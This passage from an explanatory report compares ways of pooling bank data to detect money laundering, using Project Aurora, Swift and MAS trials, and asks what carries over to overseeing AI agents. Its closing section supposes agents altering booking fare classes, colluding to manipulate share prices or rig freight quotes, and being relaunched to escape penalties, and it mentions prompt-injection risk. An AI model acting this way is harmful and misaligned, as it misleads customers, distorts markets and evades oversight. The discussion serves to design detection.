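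The researchers then planted two kinds of money laundering. In *complex layering*, money spreads from one account through several layers of other accounts and comes together at the end, minus a small payment to helpers at each step. In *smurfing*, criminals split the money into amounts small enough to avoid reporting rules.

Several detection methods were used to look for the launderers, first with one bank's data, then with one country's and finally with all six countries'. The benchmark was a set of fixed rules like those banks commonly use. The best of the other methods was a *graph neural network*, a machine-learning model that analyses both accounts and the connections between them.

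In a second round, the researchers protected the pooled data by encrypting account details and adding noise to the payments. They had hoped to encrypt everything and run the calculations on the encrypted data, but the files became too large. They also tested *federated learning*, in which each bank trains a shared model on its own data and passes on only the changes to the model. The table scales the number of false alarms so that fixed rules at single banks produce 1,000.

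| What the banks share | Detection method | Launderers found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Fixed rules | Up to 25% | 1,000 |
| Nothing | Machine learning | More than twice as many | About 600 |
| Changes to a shared model | Machine learning | Slightly under 70% | About 600 |
| Protected data within each country | Machine learning | About 60% | Not far above 200 |
| Protected data within each country, and model changes between countries | Machine learning | About 70% | Not far above 200 |
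| Protected data across all six countries | Machine learning | About 75% | About 200 |

The BIS's headline result is that pooling with machine learning detected up to three times as many launderers and cut false alarms by up to 80%. Both figures compare the last row with the first, so they combine the effects of pooling and better software. A bank that switched to machine learning without sharing anything would have found more than twice as many launderers. Pooling then raised detection from above 50% to 75%, which is at most 1.5 times as many.

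Pooling made a bigger difference to false alarms, which fell from about 600 to 200. Each false alarm adds to investigators' workload and puts an innocent customer under suspicion. Federated learning produced no fewer false alarms than one bank could achieve alone. The shared model learns what laundering looks like at other banks, but each bank applies it only to its own accounts and can't trace money once it leaves the bank.

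All these figures probably overstate how well machine learning would work in practice. The researchers knew which accounts belonged to launderers and trained the best models on that information, whereas a real bank knows only about the launderers it has caught. They also assumed that criminals would not change their methods, that no data would be missing and that every bank would use the same format. Without those advantages, both a real pool and the single banks would presumably do worse.

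### The search for results on real payments

Swift, the cooperative that carries payment messages between banks, ran a test with 13 financial institutions on fraud in international payments that better isolates the effect of sharing. Swift (2025) reported that a model trained by federated learning on ten million artificial transactions was twice as effective at spotting known frauds as a model trained on one institution's data. The announcement gives no figure for false alarms, on which federated learning had disappointing results in Project Aurora. Swift planned a second phase with real transactions.

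The BIS also wants to move *Project Aurora* to real data. In a July 2025 update to the project's page, it announced a series of real-world trials and asked banks and others to submit case studies, but reported no results.

Singapore has got further, with MAS announcing a trial in May 2026 that combines historical transactions from five banks to detect scams. The banks replace account numbers with hashes that only the bank supplying the data can trace back to a customer. Authorised staff work with the data in a monitored environment and will delete it all at the end, according to Mondo Visione's *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Collaborates With Banking Industry To Harness Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Chia (2026), the head of MAS, expects findings in 2027 and said in *Remarks on the MAS Annual Report 2025/2026* that they would help decide whether to set up a permanent pool for the industry,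 so Singapore may end up with both a trigger for sharing and a pool.

So far, the evidence that pooling catches more financial crime comes mainly from artificial data. The evidence from real customers comes mainly from COSMIC, where banks share information only after a warning sign. The banks' experience gives reason to expect that pooling AI agents' records would help, but no reliable figure for how much.

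### What carries over to AI agents

Some of finance's solutions would work for AI agents with little change. A pool for travel bookings could hold a code for each customer and agent, the order numbers, the fare class, the price and the time, while names and conversations stayed with the companies. An investigator who found that one agency's AI agents repeatedly changed "economy" to "any class" could request the details of those bookings. The companies would supply data to the pool but could not search it, so an airline could not use it to study its rivals' fares.

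The CAT also shows how quickly the volume of records can grow. The number of price quotes for US options grew almost 28-fold between January 2017 and March 2025, largely because computers can post and change quotes at almost no cost. Agents can negotiate at similarly low cost, so a pool that recorded every offer between them could soon cost several times its budget, and the participants would have to agree on who pays.

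The biggest difference is that an order for shares has a few standard fields, all of which the law can specify, while much of what agents do is conversation. Agents' purchases and payments can have standard fields too, as the new card-payment protocols show, but standard fields can't capture a misleading hint in a conversation. A language model could read the conversation and fill in a form about it, but it would make mistakes and be vulnerable to prompt injection.

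Financial firms also know who their customers are, because the law requires them to check before opening an account. When a Singaporean bank closes an account, the customer can't simply return under another name. Many agents, however, have no verified owner. Idowu and colleagues note that a developer can relaunch a punished agent as a slightly altered version with a clean reputation, and that nobody has settled how much an agent must change before it counts as a new one. Any penalty therefore has to fall on the owner, which is impossible in an open environment where the owner is unknown.

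People investigating AI agents also have fewer examples to learn from. Banks and police have studied money laundering for decades, so Project Aurora's researchers could plant well-known patterns in their data. Nobody has a comparable set of confirmed cases in which agents from several companies caused harm together. Pooled agent records would therefore at first be more useful for testing specific suspicions than for training a model to find new ones.

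The SEC can demand records because US law gives it authority over exchanges and brokers. MAS has similar authority over banks in Singapore. No regulator has such authority over every company whose agents buy, sell or negotiate, though a single agent may deal with a bank, a hotel and a hospital on the same day.

These differences matter least where agents already work inside a regulated market. If two investors' agents manipulated a share price together, their orders would reach the CAT through their brokers, under the investors' customer codes. Regulators could find the pattern, identify the investors and demand whatever traces they had kept. If the same two agents rigged quotes for freight contracts, the quotes would be in the separate logs of the companies that sent and received them, and no regulator would have pooled records to search for the pattern.
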